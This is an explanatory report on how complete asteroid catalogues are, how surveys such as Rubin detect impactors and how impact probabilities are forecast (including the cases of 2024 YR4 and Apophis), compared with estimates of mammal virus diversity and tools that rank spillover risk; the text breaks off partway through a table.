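The estimates disagree partly because they use different definitions. The 47% and 55% figures are for objects brighter than H = 22, whereas the 38% figure is for objects more than 140 metres across, including dark asteroids that the brightness limit excludes. Astronomers have also recalculated the absolute magnitudes of many known asteroids since Harris and Chodas published. Nugent and colleagues note that the study behind the 38% figure describes its result as consistent with theirs after accounting for this.

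NASA's own figures are closer together. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of the share found as about 45% in April 2025. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 11,373 known objects over 140 metres and an estimated 14,000 still to find, which also works out to 45% found. The most recent official figure is slightly lower. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said in February 2026 that there were roughly 25,000 such objects and that the agency had located about 40% of them. Forty percent of 25,000 is 10,000, fewer than NASA had listed six months earlier, so the 40% is probably a round number rather than a real decline.

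Completeness, the share of objects already found, also falls sharply as the size threshold drops. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) puts it at about 95% for asteroids around a kilometre across, 40% between 140 metres and a kilometre, and 10% between 45 and 140 metres. Even a modest drop in the threshold from 140 to about 100 metres matters, because astronomers have found only 26–34% of objects above the lower size, according to *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025).

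Estimates of the share found also differ for the largest asteroids. NASA's count of 874 found and about 50 remaining comes to 95%, but *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites 88% for those more than a kilometre in diameter. By that estimate, the 1998 goal, which NASA regards as met, has been narrowly missed so far. In 2003, astronomers believed they had found 60% of 1,000 to 1,200 large objects, or 600 to 720. If the true total is about 940, they had found between 64% and 77%, a larger share than they thought.

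### How many viruses do mammals carry?

Virologists have no equivalent of the 140-metre size threshold for asteroids, because nobody can measure a new virus and tell how much harm it could do. Instead, they usually include any virus from a family known to infect people, even though a great many of these viruses are harmless.

The first well-known estimate started from a single species of bat. Anthony and colleagues (2013), in *A Strategy To Estimate Unknown Viral Diversity in Mammals*, repeatedly sampled the Indian flying fox and found 55 viruses from nine families. Most turned up many times, so a calculation much like the one for asteroids suggested that only about three more remained, for a total of 58. The estimate for this bat was probably roughly accurate, at least for viruses that the team's tests could detect.

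The team then multiplied 58 by the number of known mammal species, about 5,500, to get roughly 320,000 viruses. This step is much less secure because it assumes that every mammal species carries as many viruses as the flying fox and that no two species share a virus. If two species each have 58 viruses and share 20 of them, they have 96 between them, not 116.

To account for the overlap, Carlson and colleagues (2019), in *Global estimates of mammalian viral diversity accounting for host sharing*, used records of which viruses infect which animals to work out how the number of viruses grows as more host species are added. It grows more slowly than the number of hosts, because some of each new host's viruses have already been counted. They estimated that there are about 40,000 viruses across all mammals.

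A simple calculation shows why sharing makes such a difference. Suppose that doubling the number of host species multiplies the number of viruses by 1.69 instead of 2. That looks like a small change, but going from one species to 5,500 takes more than twelve doublings. Starting from 58 viruses, the total comes to about 40,000 instead of 320,000. (The factor of 1.69 is chosen here to match the two totals and is not a result from the study.)

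The Global Virome Project used a far higher estimate, which Carroll and colleagues put at more than 1.6 million and which is usually quoted as 1.67 million. It covers waterfowl as well as mammals, and 25 virus families instead of nine. At the same average number per family, the added families would raise the 320,000 estimate to about 890,000, which explains much of the increase but not all of it.

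The catalogue's estimated completeness depends heavily on which of these totals is used. A database that Gibb and colleagues used for the study described below contained 1,756 identified mammal viruses, which is about 4% of 40,000, 0.5% of 320,000 or 0.1% of 1.6 million. The highest estimate for mammal viruses is about forty times the lowest, compared with less than one and a half times for asteroids over 140 metres.

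#### Are virologists running out of new viruses?

In *Mammal virus diversity estimates are unstable due to accelerating discovery effort* (2022), Gibb, Albery and colleagues looked for signs that virologists had found most of the viruses in any group of mammals. They collected 6,571 links between a mammal species and a virus known to infect it, and recorded the year each link was first reported, from 1930 to 2018. They left out later years because reporting delays would have made discovery seem to slow down. They also excluded farm, pet and laboratory animals from most of the analysis.

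If a list is nearly complete, new discoveries should become rarer. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of viruses discovered each year in the eight groups of mammals with the most known viruses, including bats, rodents and primates. In every group the rate was constant or rising. They found little evidence of a decline even in individual species that virologists had studied heavily. Stricter definitions, such as counting only officially recognised viruses or ignoring antibody tests, made little difference.

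They also asked whether an incomplete list could show which animals carry more viruses than others. It could if virologists had sampled all species in proportion. The researchers ranked the species by number of known viruses in each past year and compared each ranking with the 2018 ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For bats, the correlation was 0.59 for the 2010 ranking and only 0.28 for the 2001 ranking. Someone using the 2001 list to choose which bats to study would have picked largely different species from someone using the 2018 list.

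The record for bats changed so much because the 2002 SARS epidemic drew attention and money to them. Asteroid catalogues are biased toward objects that are easy to see, but people create the bias in virus records themselves by searching animals in which others have already found many viruses. They then find more, which strengthens the impression that those animals are unusual. Any attempt to rank viruses or their hosts by danger starts from this uneven record.

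A limitation of the study is that the number of papers on animal viruses was growing exponentially over the same period, so virologists could have been finding more new viruses each year but fewer per hour of work. Gibb and colleagues checked whether the link between papers and known viruses was weakening, as it should when few viruses in a group remain to be found, and saw no sign of it. That check is indirect, though, and work on the flying fox shows that intensive study of one species can bring the list of its viruses close to completion.

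### When to trust a count

A count becomes trustworthy once new finds are rare compared with repeats. The next table shows why, using a list of 10,000 members as an example. It shows how the estimated population changes if the share of repeats is wrong by five percentage points in either direction.

| Share of finds that are repeats | Estimated population | Range if the share is off by five points |
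|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 67,000 to 200,000 |
| 40% | 25,000 | 22,000 to 29,000 |
| 90% | 11,100 | 10,500 to 11,800 |

Even a flawed sample gives a good estimate of the total number of hazards when nearly everything searchers see is already on the list, but a small bias can double the estimate when few sightings are repeats.

The test has to be applied above a stated threshold. The ESA NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports 2,698 near-Earth objects discovered since the start of the year, but most new finds are small. Astronomers discovered 19 asteroids more than a kilometre across in 2011 and only four in 2022, although annual discoveries of all sizes had more than tripled. The count is therefore reliable for the largest asteroids but still a rough estimate for those of ten metres.

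Repeats must also come from a search of the whole population. A team that returns to the same cave every year will soon see mostly familiar viruses, but this shows only that it has found most of the viruses in that cave. To learn about bats in general, it would have to sample new places and species and check whether their viruses were familiar too.

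## Searching for asteroids and measuring the warning that results

Astronomers search for the large asteroids still missing from the list by repeatedly photographing the same parts of the sky and looking for dots that move. The warning they get depends on both whether and when they find an asteroid.

### From a moving dot to a catalogue entry

A survey telescope photographs a patch of sky and photographs it again later the same night. The stars stay in place between images, but an asteroid shifts slightly. Software compares the images and links the dots that could be one moving object into a short track, called a tracklet.

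One tracklet is not enough to calculate an orbit. A nearby asteroid and a distant one can leave nearly the same short track, so the software has to find the object again on other nights and link the tracklets. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (Cheng, Scolnic and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new American telescope in Chile. Rubin has to detect an asteroid at least twice, no more than 90 minutes apart, on each of at least three nights within 15 days.

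The rule is strict because a sensitive telescope detects so many asteroids that software could easily mistake tracklets from two different asteroids for a single object. Pan-STARRS, an older survey in Hawaii, can report tracklets from a single night, so other telescopes can check them early.

The Minor Planet Center then decides whether the measurements are of a new object. Other telescopes follow the asteroid for as long as they can, because a longer measured path lets astronomers calculate its orbit more accurately. Faint asteroids soon become too dim for smaller telescopes. In December 2026, ESA's NEO Coordination Centre reported that only larger telescopes could keep following the recently discovered asteroid 2026 VY8 on its current pass. If the measured path is too short, astronomers may not know where to look for the asteroid years later and may lose it.

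People outside Rubin Observatory can also look for asteroids in its data, but they need its approval before the Minor Planet Center will consider their finds, according to the observatory's *Guidance for submitting Rubin (X05) Solar System discoveries to the MPC* (2026). The observatory wants to keep mistaken orbits out of the catalogue as many new discoveries arrive.

### What the telescopes have found so far

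ESA's NEO Coordination Centre counted 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids at the start of December 2026. ESA's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered* (2025) gives earlier totals of about 1,000 at the beginning of the century, 15,000 in 2016 and 30,000 in 2022. In it, the centre's manager, Luca Conversi, called the growth exponential, though the rate of discovery has lately looked more like a steady one. Astronomers found 3,398 near-Earth objects in 2025, which the centre's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) described as in line with the previous five years, and the 2026 total is running a few hundred behind.

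The Rubin Observatory should speed up the search. Its ten-year survey began on 30 June 2026, the day Brookhaven National Laboratory published *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). The telescope takes an image about every 40 seconds and covers the whole southern sky every few nights. Over the decade it will observe each point about 800 times, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which helps fund the observatory.

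Rubin can also detect objects six to ten times fainter than the earlier surveys Pan-STARRS and the Catalina Sky Survey can. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues, 2025) gives Rubin's limit as about magnitude 24, compared with 21.5 to 22 for the other two.

During a month and a half of trial observations in the summer of 2025, Rubin found more than 11,000 new asteroids, according to *Early Data from NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* by AURA, the association of universities that runs the NSF's astronomy laboratory. Only 33 were near-Earth objects, the largest about 500 metres wide, and none was a threat. Rubin also saw more than 80,000 known asteroids, including some that astronomers had lost track of.

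NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find the asteroids that are hardest to see from the ground. It will work from a point 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun, and NASA plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027. The telescope is only 50 centimetres across, according to JPL's *NEO Surveyor*, but it will detect the heat that asteroids give off instead of the sunlight they reflect. Even a dark surface warms in the Sun and glows in the infrared. By observing in two infrared bands, the telescope can measure an asteroid's temperature and estimate its size.

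A six-metre sunshade will let NEO Surveyor observe as close as 45 degrees to the Sun, where asteroids with orbits like the Earth's are easier to find. The survey will last at least five years. NASA aims to find at least two-thirds of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger, according to the Japanese space-news site sorae's *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026).

### What share of all asteroids will Rubin list?

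Kurlander and colleagues used a program called Sorcha to simulate Rubin's survey of an artificial population of asteroids. The program calculated which asteroids would appear in each planned exposure and whether each would be detected often enough to link the detections. By the end of the simulated survey, the number of known near-Earth objects had risen to about 127,000.

For asteroids over 140 metres, Cheng and colleagues report a result of roughly 53% from this simulation. AURA says that astronomers will know of about 70% once Rubin has finished its work. The two figures are probably compatible, because the 53% seems to be the share that Rubin detects by itself, whereas the 70% includes the 40% that AURA says are already known. If Rubin found 53% of the remaining 60%, the total would be about 72%.

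Rubin should discover about 70% of the main asteroid belt in the first two years. It will keep finding near-Earth objects throughout the decade, because many of them spend years too far away to see, or on the far side of the Sun, before they come back into view.

### What share of impactors would Rubin find in time?

The share of impactors found in time could be lower than 53%, because an asteroid that Rubin lists in 2035 counts towards that figure even if it would have hit the Earth in 2031. But impactors should be easier to find on average, because they come close to the Earth by definition, while many near-Earth objects never do.

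Ordinary simulations can't answer this question because they contain almost no impactors. An earlier team had to generate about 180 million artificial asteroids to get 3,000 that hit the Earth. Cheng and colleagues started with only 135,000 simulated near-Earth objects and looked for orbits that crossed the Earth's. They kept each orbit's shape and tilt but changed the timing so that the asteroid and the Earth reached the crossing together. About one asteroid in eight was suitable, which gave 17,424 impactors.

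The team spread the impacts evenly over the ten years of Rubin's survey and ran them through Sorcha. Warning time starts when the software first links the asteroid's tracklets.

| Diameter | Impactors simulated | Discovered | Warning of any length | More than a year's warning | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 59 | 79.7% | 64% | 39.0% | 1,218 days |
| 50–140 m | 199 | 50.3% | 33% | 10.1% | 106 days |
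| 20–50 m | 2,747 | 26.8% | 14% | 2.1% | 22 days |
| 10–20 m | 14,419 | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 12 days |

The "discovered" column gives the paper's headline results, which probably overstate how many impactors Rubin would find in time. The column to its right adds up the paper's breakdown of warning times, and the totals are clearly lower. Rubin apparently linked the remaining asteroids only after the date of impact. This can happen because the simulation's impactors only have to pass within about six million kilometres of Earth (0.04 of the Earth-Sun distance), and an asteroid that misses can still appear in later images. The paper's text supports this reading, since it reports that Rubin identifies fewer than 6% of the smallest group before impact.

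The median warning can also mislead, because it excludes every asteroid that gave no warning. For the largest group it is more than three years, but counting all 59 asteroids lowers it to between one and six months.

Cheng and colleagues describe the 79.7% as comparable to the 90% goal that Congress set for NASA, but that goal covers all near-Earth objects above 140 metres, not just impactors.

#### How far to trust the figures

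The top group has only 59 asteroids, so chance could shift its results a good deal. The 95% range is about 68% to 88% for the share discovered and about 28% to 52% for the share with more than a year's warning. The groups below 50 metres are large enough that random error matters little.

The ten-year window is a bigger limitation. However good the telescope is, a survey can give at most three years' warning of an asteroid that hits three years after the survey starts. Across all the simulated impacts, the longest possible warning averages five years. A tenth of the impacts happen in the first year, so no survey that started with an empty catalogue could give a year's warning of more than 90% of the impacts. When the team left out impacts before May 2027, the median warning for the largest group rose by 233 days, but the share discovered hardly changed, at 80.9%.

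The simulation also begins with an empty list, although astronomers have already found nearly half of the real asteroids over 140 metres. This doesn't make its results too pessimistic, because none of the known asteroids has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth soon. A large impactor in the next ten years would almost certainly be one that earlier surveys had missed, and Rubin would probably find it harder to detect than an average asteroid of that size.

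Kiker and colleagues ran another simulation, which included impacts after the end of the survey. In it, Rubin discovered 70.4% of impactors over 140 metres. This is still well above the 53% for near-Earth objects in general, which supports the idea that impactors are easier to find.

Short warnings are less of a problem for small asteroids. The one that exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013 was about 20 metres across and released as much energy as 500,000 tonnes of TNT. Twelve days' warning would be enough to tell people to keep away from windows or leave the area. Astronomers already occasionally find smaller objects before impact. They discovered four in 2024 and tracked them until impact, but found none beforehand in 2025.

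Even the median warning of 1,218 days, about 3.3 years, would be too short to deflect a large asteroid if building the spacecraft and flying it to the asteroid took five years.

### Too faint, or seen but never linked

Cheng and colleagues examined why Rubin missed so many impactors by tracing what happened to each one. Only five of the 17,424 never entered the telescope's field of view, so pointing it at more of the sky would make almost no difference.

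About 66% of the missed asteroids were too faint to detect, some because they never became bright enough and others because they moved so fast that their light spread into a streak during the 30-second exposure. The remaining 34% appeared in at least one image, but Rubin never collected enough detections in the right pattern to link them.

| Diameter | Missed because too faint | Missed because never linked |
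|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 17% | 83% |
| 50–140 m | 26% | 74% |
| 20–50 m | 50% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 69% | 31% |

A more sensitive telescope would therefore help mainly with small asteroids. Rubin had photographed ten of the 12 impactors it missed in the largest group.

Linking fails so often because the schedule provides barely enough observations. Eight hundred visits in ten years is 80 a year. If Rubin makes all of them in pairs on the same night, and a patch of sky is well placed for half the year, that patch gets one pair every four or five nights, or just over three every 15 days on average. The rule requires three, so one cloudy night can prevent linking.

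An asteroid visible for months gets many such chances, but an asteroid visible for two weeks may get only a single chance. Rubin typically first detects impactors under 50 metres at about a tenth of the Earth-Sun distance, which an asteroid moving at 15 km/s covers in less than 12 days. It first detects those over 140 metres about ten times farther away.

Rubin's managers could schedule more frequent visits to each patch of sky, but astronomers also need the telescope to study distant galaxies and exploding stars, and the managers did not design its schedule around impactors. Cheng and colleagues used an older version of that schedule, so the final one may do somewhat better or worse. Looser rules for linking detections could also recover some asteroids, but they would give astronomers more false ones to check.

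### What a fast, shallow survey adds

The Argus Array, a planned set of telescopes in the northern hemisphere, will watch the whole visible sky at once and photograph it every minute or less. Cheng and colleagues expected it to start observing in 2027.

This speed comes with lower sensitivity. In the simulation, Argus reaches magnitude 19.6 and Rubin about 23.95, so an asteroid has to look 55 times brighter for Argus to detect it than for Rubin. At the same distance and with the same kind of surface, it has to be more than seven times as wide. A 140-metre asteroid is about as hard to detect with Argus as a 19-metre one is with Rubin.

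On the same simulated impactors, the paper gives Argus discovery rates of 61% above 140 metres, 10% between 50 and 140 metres, and less than 1% below 50 metres. Even these rates may be too high, because they may include every asteroid that Argus detected, linked or not. They correspond to 109 discoveries, but the paper's loss analysis counts only 74, plus 35 asteroids that Argus detected but failed to link.

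Nearly half of the discoveries come in the last week before impact. Argus would therefore do little for deflection, but it could identify some of the asteroids that Rubin photographs but fails to link. In one example from the paper, Rubin detects an impactor first, but on nights too far apart to link the detections. As the asteroid nears the Earth, it becomes bright enough for Argus to record it many times in one night and link those detections easily.

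It is unclear how often this would happen, because Cheng and colleagues simulated the surveys separately and did not work out how many impactors the two would find together. They suggest that Rubin and Argus could share their unlinked detections with each other. They also made cautious assumptions about Argus. Its astronomers plan to add images together to reveal fainter objects, but the design of its asteroid-finding software isn't final, so the simulation used Rubin's linking rule, which doesn't suit a telescope that can take hundreds of pictures of the same asteroid in a night.

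### Where decades of warning come from

None of these telescopes can give thirty years' warning by spotting an asteroid on its final approach. Most of the simulated impactors have orbits 1.5 to 1.8 times the size of the Earth's and go round the Sun in about two years, so one on its final approach is at most months from impact.

But on some of its earlier orbits, the same asteroid passed close enough for a telescope to see. An asteroid that will hit in 2070 will complete roughly twenty orbits between 2030 and the impact. Astronomers need to see it on only one of the early orbits, provided they can then work out its path.

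For an impact that far away, the share of asteroids on the list becomes the figure that matters. A rough calculation suggests how high it could get for those over 140 metres. Existing surveys have found about 45%, Rubin should detect 53%, and NEO Surveyor is meant to find at least 67%. If each survey's chance of finding an asteroid did not depend on what the others had found, the share that all three missed would be

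$$0.55 \times 0.47 \times 0.33 \approx 0.09.$$

The list would then be about 91% complete when Rubin finishes in 2036, just enough to meet the goal that Congress set for 2020. The real figure will probably be lower, because an asteroid that is hard for one telescope to see tends to be hard for the others. NEO Surveyor should reduce this problem, since it can detect dark asteroids and look closer to the Sun.

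Surveys have no prospect of listing every 20-metre asteroid, as there are millions if those down to ten metres are included. Warning of these will have to come from watching for them on their final approach. If a survey in 2030 lists a large asteroid that will hit in 2070, people will have forty years' warning, but they will have only months or weeks if every survey misses it until its final approach.

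## Turning a catalogue entry into a forecast

An asteroid's catalogue entry is mostly a list of positions and the times when telescopes recorded them. Astronomers can use these to calculate where the asteroid will be in thirty years and how likely it is to hit the Earth. A virus's entry is mostly a genetic sequence, and nobody has yet found a way to use one to predict when the virus will cause an outbreak or to reliably estimate how likely that is.

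### From positions to a probability

A telescope image gives two angles, which fix the asteroid's position among the stars at a known moment but not its distance. An orbit takes six numbers to describe, three for the asteroid's position at some moment and three for its velocity, so three images are enough in principle. But every measurement contains some error, so astronomers collect as many images as they can.

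Software starts with a trial orbit and works out where the asteroid should have appeared in each image. It then adjusts the orbit to minimize the squared differences between the calculated and measured positions, giving more weight to more precise measurements. This produces a best-fitting orbit and a range of others that fit almost as well.

The forecast has to cover that whole range. One method is to draw thousands of possible orbits from it at random, follow each one forward under the gravity of the Sun, Moon and planets, and count how many end in a collision. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) used this method to estimate the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 will hit the Moon. Of about 10,000 simulated copies of the asteroid, 410 hit the Moon, a probability of 4.1%.

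By the date of the forecast, the copies have spread into a long, thin region. Astronomers usually know the plane of an orbit well, but a small error in the estimated time per lap adds up with every lap. 2024 YR4 takes about four years to go round the Sun. If that estimate were wrong by one minute, the asteroid would be two minutes early or late after two laps. It moves at about 38 km/s when it crosses the Earth's orbit, so it would be about 4,500 km from its predicted position.

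### Why the probability rises before it falls

Suppose the region is a straight line that passes through the Earth, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. The chance of an impact is then the Earth's diameter, about 12,700 km, divided by the length of the line.

| Length of the region | Chance of impact if it covers the Earth | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 km | 0.6% | 0 |
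| 1,000,000 km | 1.3% | 0 |
| 400,000 km | 3.2% | 0 |
| 100,000 km | 13% | 0 |

New measurements shorten the region. The Earth then takes up more of it, so the probability rises as long as the region still covers the Earth. The probability drops to zero once it doesn't.

An impact probability can rise even if the earlier figure was correct. If new measurements shorten the region of possible positions from 2,000,000 km to 400,000 km, there is a one-in-five chance that it still includes the Earth, which would raise the probability from 0.64% to 3.2%. Otherwise the probability drops to zero. The average is still 0.64%, since that is one-fifth of 3.2%, but only the one asteroid in five whose probability rises gets into the news.

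The chance that the probability ever reaches some higher level is therefore at most the present probability divided by that level. If an asteroid now has a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, the chance that this estimate ever reaches 10% is at most one in ten.

In a real region, the asteroid is most likely to be near the middle, and the probability falls gradually toward zero at the ends. The Earth's gravity also makes the planet a wider target, by about a third for an asteroid as fast as 2024 YR4.

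### The case of 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile, part of the NASA-funded ATLAS survey, photographed an unknown asteroid that had passed the Earth two days earlier at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how telescopes in Arizona, Japan and Australia detected the asteroid over the next few hours. The Minor Planet Center announced the discovery 12 hours after the first image.

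Centres at JPL and ESA, and NEODyS in Italy, calculate impact probabilities independently. All three quickly found a chance of about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. That figure comes from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA by a US Air Force colonel who interviewed 36 of the people involved.

Radar measures an asteroid's distance directly, so it might have settled the matter within days. But the one suitable working radar, at Goldstone in California, could have reached the asteroid only until about 29 December, when its risk rating was just starting to rise. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico could have observed it for longer, but the telescope had collapsed in 2020. Lance Benner, who leads JPL's asteroid radar research, told Borzych that Arecibo would probably have ruled out the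 impact early on.

#### The climb to 3%

The probability rose through January. Around the middle of the month Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at JPL, told NASA there was a 70% chance that it would pass 1%. By the rule above, that implies a probability of at least 0.7% at the time. About a week later the centres' estimates ranged from 0.5% to 0.99%. The centres used largely the same observations but differed over which ones to reject and how to weight the rest.

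The centres compared their choices in two technical meetings. They kept their own methods and accepted small differences, but agreed that their impact probabilities should all cross 1% at the same time (Farnocchia 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*). They did so on 27 January.

An impact probability of 1% triggers official warnings. Reaching it also raised 2024 YR4 to level 3 on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, sent the United Nations its first notification outside an exercise.

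Such an alarm is much more common than an impact. An asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years, and only about one in a hundred of those whose impact probability reaches 1% hit. Farnocchia therefore describes reaching a 1% probability as a once-in-50-years event.

Meanwhile, astronomers were searching archives for older images. 2024 YR4 would also have come near the Earth's orbit in 2016 and 2020, and one genuine image from either year would have shortened the uncertainty region enormously, but they found none that they trusted. Someone suggested a sighting from 2018, but the asteroid would have been at magnitude 29 then, far too faint for that telescope. A mistaken match could have produced a false alarm or, worse, a false all-clear. The ATLAS team did find a faint streak in an image taken two days before the discovery, which helped a little.

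The asteroid was fading quickly and would not be visible from the ground again until 2028. On 4 February Farnocchia presented simulations of how the impact probability might change before the asteroid faded from view. It would probably fall below 0.1%, but in the worst case it would exceed 20%. If astronomers had still not known in 2028 whether the asteroid would hit Earth, engineers would have had only four years to build a spacecraft and reach it.

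Moonlight then prevented observations for about a week. On 18 February, using a few new measurements, JPL put the probability at 3.1%, ESA at 2.8% and NEODyS at 2.3%. JPL's figure was a record for any asteroid wider than 30 metres, according to ESA. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's estimate. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) reported that it had fallen to 0.001% by 25 February, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* gave a probability of 0.004%.

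#### The Moon

The shrinking region no longer covered the Earth, but it still covered the Moon. James Webb Space Telescope observations of the asteroid in May 2025 raised the estimated chance of a lunar impact from 3.8% to 4.3%. Such an impact would not have endangered people on the Earth, but the debris could have damaged satellites.

*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers behind this probability. It describes the asteroid's position in December 2032 as a distance along the region from a point near the Earth. In 2025 the best estimate was 269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true distance was between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with that centre and width has about 4.2% of its area in that range, close to the published 4.3%.

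Webb observed the asteroid again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and the estimate became 280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km. The nearest edge of the strip was 28 standard deviations away, which ruled out an impact. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre (NASA (2026) gives 21,200 km because it measures from the surface). The asteroid had not changed course, and the new position was only half a standard deviation from the old estimate.

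The asteroid was very difficult to observe because it was at magnitude 30.5, about 25 times fainter than anything ground-based telescopes can detect. No one had recorded a fainter near-Earth object. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, astronomers had found only two short periods when Webb might see it against enough stars with precisely known positions. Three groups then measured the images separately and got matching results.

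The new orbit also rules out any impact with Earth for the next hundred years. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) confirms this and gives the asteroid's diameter as about 61 metres.

More than 60 observatories and other instruments contributed over 500 observations of 2024 YR4, including some from the largest telescopes in the world. Few asteroids will get this much attention. De Wit and colleagues expect the new surveys to discover many more asteroids of this size, most of which will soon fade from view. The catalogue could then grow faster than astronomers can work out which asteroids in it are dangerous.

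### What limits a long forecast

Before 2024 YR4, the most serious alarm had been over Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide. In December 2004, astronomers briefly gave it an almost 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. The alarm ended within days, when they found the asteroid in archived images taken three months before its discovery. They have since tracked it for two more decades, including by radar, and have ruled out an impact for the next few centuries, according to *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (Brož, Binzel and colleagues, 2026).

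Forecasting Apophis much further ahead is hard because in April 2029 it will pass only about 38,000 km from the Earth's centre, which will magnify any error in its orbit. If two copies of the asteroid approached on almost the same path, the Earth's gravity would bend the path of the nearer one slightly more. The two would then take different times to circle the Sun and would drift apart. To come back and hit the Earth later, an asteroid would have to pass through one of the small regions that astronomers call keyholes.

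Brož and colleagues consider it impossible to predict what will happen to Apophis itself over thousands of years or more. They can only give odds for objects like it, which last about 30 million years on average and 19% of which eventually hit the Earth. These figures help estimate how often impacts happen, but they don't provide a date to prepare for.

Heat also limits forecasts. The Sun warms one side of a spinning asteroid, and as that side turns away, it gives off the heat in a different direction. This produces a slight push, known as the Yarkovsky effect. On Bennu, an asteroid about 500 metres wide, the push equals the weight of three grapes, according to NASA.

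That is enough to shrink Bennu's orbit by about 284 metres a year, as Chesley, Farnocchia and colleagues (2014), in *Orbit and Bulk Density of the OSIRIS-REx Target Asteroid (101955) Bennu*, measured. A smaller orbit takes less time, so Bennu gets ahead of where gravity alone would put it, and its lead grows with the square of the time. If P is the time per lap, about 1.2 years for Bennu, then after t years

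$$\text{lead} \approx \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2\pi}{P} \times 0.284\ \text{km} \times t^2 \approx 1.1\,t^2\ \text{km}.$$

The lead is about 110 km after ten years, 2,800 km after fifty, and 11,000 km (nearly the diameter of the Earth) after a century. Forecasters could safely ignore the effect over a decade but not over a century.

They therefore need to measure the drift precisely. Before Chesley and colleagues added radar measurements from three days in September 2011, the uncertainty in the drift was more than 20%, enough to throw off Bennu's predicted position by over 2,000 km after a century. The new measurements cut the uncertainty to 0.5%, or less than 60 km. Arecibo's radar had been without a working power supply for nearly a year, and engineers got it running just in time for the last possible measurement dates.

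Bennu will pass close to the Earth in 2135, and even with this precision we can only give probabilities for what happens after that. NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft spent more than two years near Bennu and improved the forecast further. NASA now puts the total chance of an impact by 2300 at 1 in 1,750. The date with the highest chance is 24 September 2182, at 1 in 2,700. *The science from asteroid sample return missions* (2026) still uses that total.

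*The Yarkovsky and YORP Effects* (2015) explains that measurement error is the main problem in forecasting the paths of most newly discovered asteroids, and that the effect of heat on the orbit matters for a few whose orbits are known extremely precisely. For 2024 YR4, heat would have widened the final uncertainty in the 2032 forecast by only 5%. Impact monitoring usually looks a hundred years ahead, which is ample time to deflect most asteroids.

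### What a virus entry contains

A typical entry for a newly discovered virus is a genetic sequence, often incomplete, from one animal species in one place. It often doesn't show how common the virus is, and Wille and colleagues point out that even the recorded host can be wrong. A virus found in a gut sample may have come from the animal's food, or it may infect the animal's gut bacteria.

No known law lets researchers predict an outbreak from a virus's catalogue entry, the way the law of gravity lets astronomers predict an impact from an orbit. Whether a virus spills over into people depends on its biology, but also on which animals carry it, how often people come into contact with those animals, and how the virus changes. Researchers have tried to rank viruses by risk instead.

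SpillOver, an online ranking tool, combines data and expert opinion about a virus, its hosts and their surroundings into a single score. Grange, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) used it to rank 887 viruses in *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses*. The top 12 were all already known to infect people. The team took this as evidence that the method works, but the evidence is weak because scientists have studied those viruses most. Ranking viruses already known to spill over doesn't show whether the tool can pick out the next one that will, which is a harder test.

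Wille and colleagues found that the virus in 21st place in the tool's ranking was a coronavirus known only from genome fragments of 200 to 400 letters, all from one study. A complete coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, so each fragment covered roughly 1% of it. The researchers concluded that the tool had probably ranked this virus without real data on many of the factors in its score.

#### Predicting from the genome

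Another approach needs only the virus's genome. Researchers train a computer model to find statistical differences between the genomes of viruses known to infect people and those of viruses not known to. The model can then score a new virus as soon as someone has sequenced it.

*Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences* (Mollentze, Babayan and Streicker, 2021) tested this on 861 virus species. Given one virus that infects people and one not known to, the model scored the first higher about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of another 645 animal viruses, it rated 272 as high risk and 41 as very high risk, so almost half were still suspected of being able to infect people.

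Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 viruses would cause an outbreak if people came into contact with them, and that a model could recognise those 10 as well as it recognises viruses that infect people. (In reality this is probably harder.) With a 77% score, the model could catch about 70% of the dangerous viruses while wrongly flagging about 30% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
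| Dangerous | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless | 297 | 693 | 990 |
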